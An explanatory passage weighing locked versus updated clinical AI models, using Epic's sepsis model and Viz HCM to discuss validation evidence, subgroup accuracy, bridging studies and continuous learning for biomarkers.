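The main advantage of a locked model is that its validation evidence continues to apply to the product in use. An external validation study can take years, so a company that updates its model every few months may never have one for its current version. For example, the 2021 Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model no longer applies to the current product because Epic has since changed the model.

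But locking a model also preserves its faults. Viz HCM missed a larger share of affected women than men, and more data from women might correct this. A locked model also can't adapt to new equipment or treatments, so its accuracy may decline.

The best compromise is to lock each version and release a new one only for a specific reason, such as a fault in one group of patients or a new type of scanner. Each release would need a bridging study and a test on patients whose data the developers had never used. Updates on a fixed schedule are harder to defend, since each update disrupts patients' records and may bring only a small gain. Continuous learning is the hardest to defend for a biomarker, because two readings a month apart might come from different models.

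Updates are also less of a problem for a measurement than for a predictive score, because a better version should bring readings closer to the same true value. A predictive score has no true value to approach, so only a comparison of the two versions can establish what its values mean after retraining.
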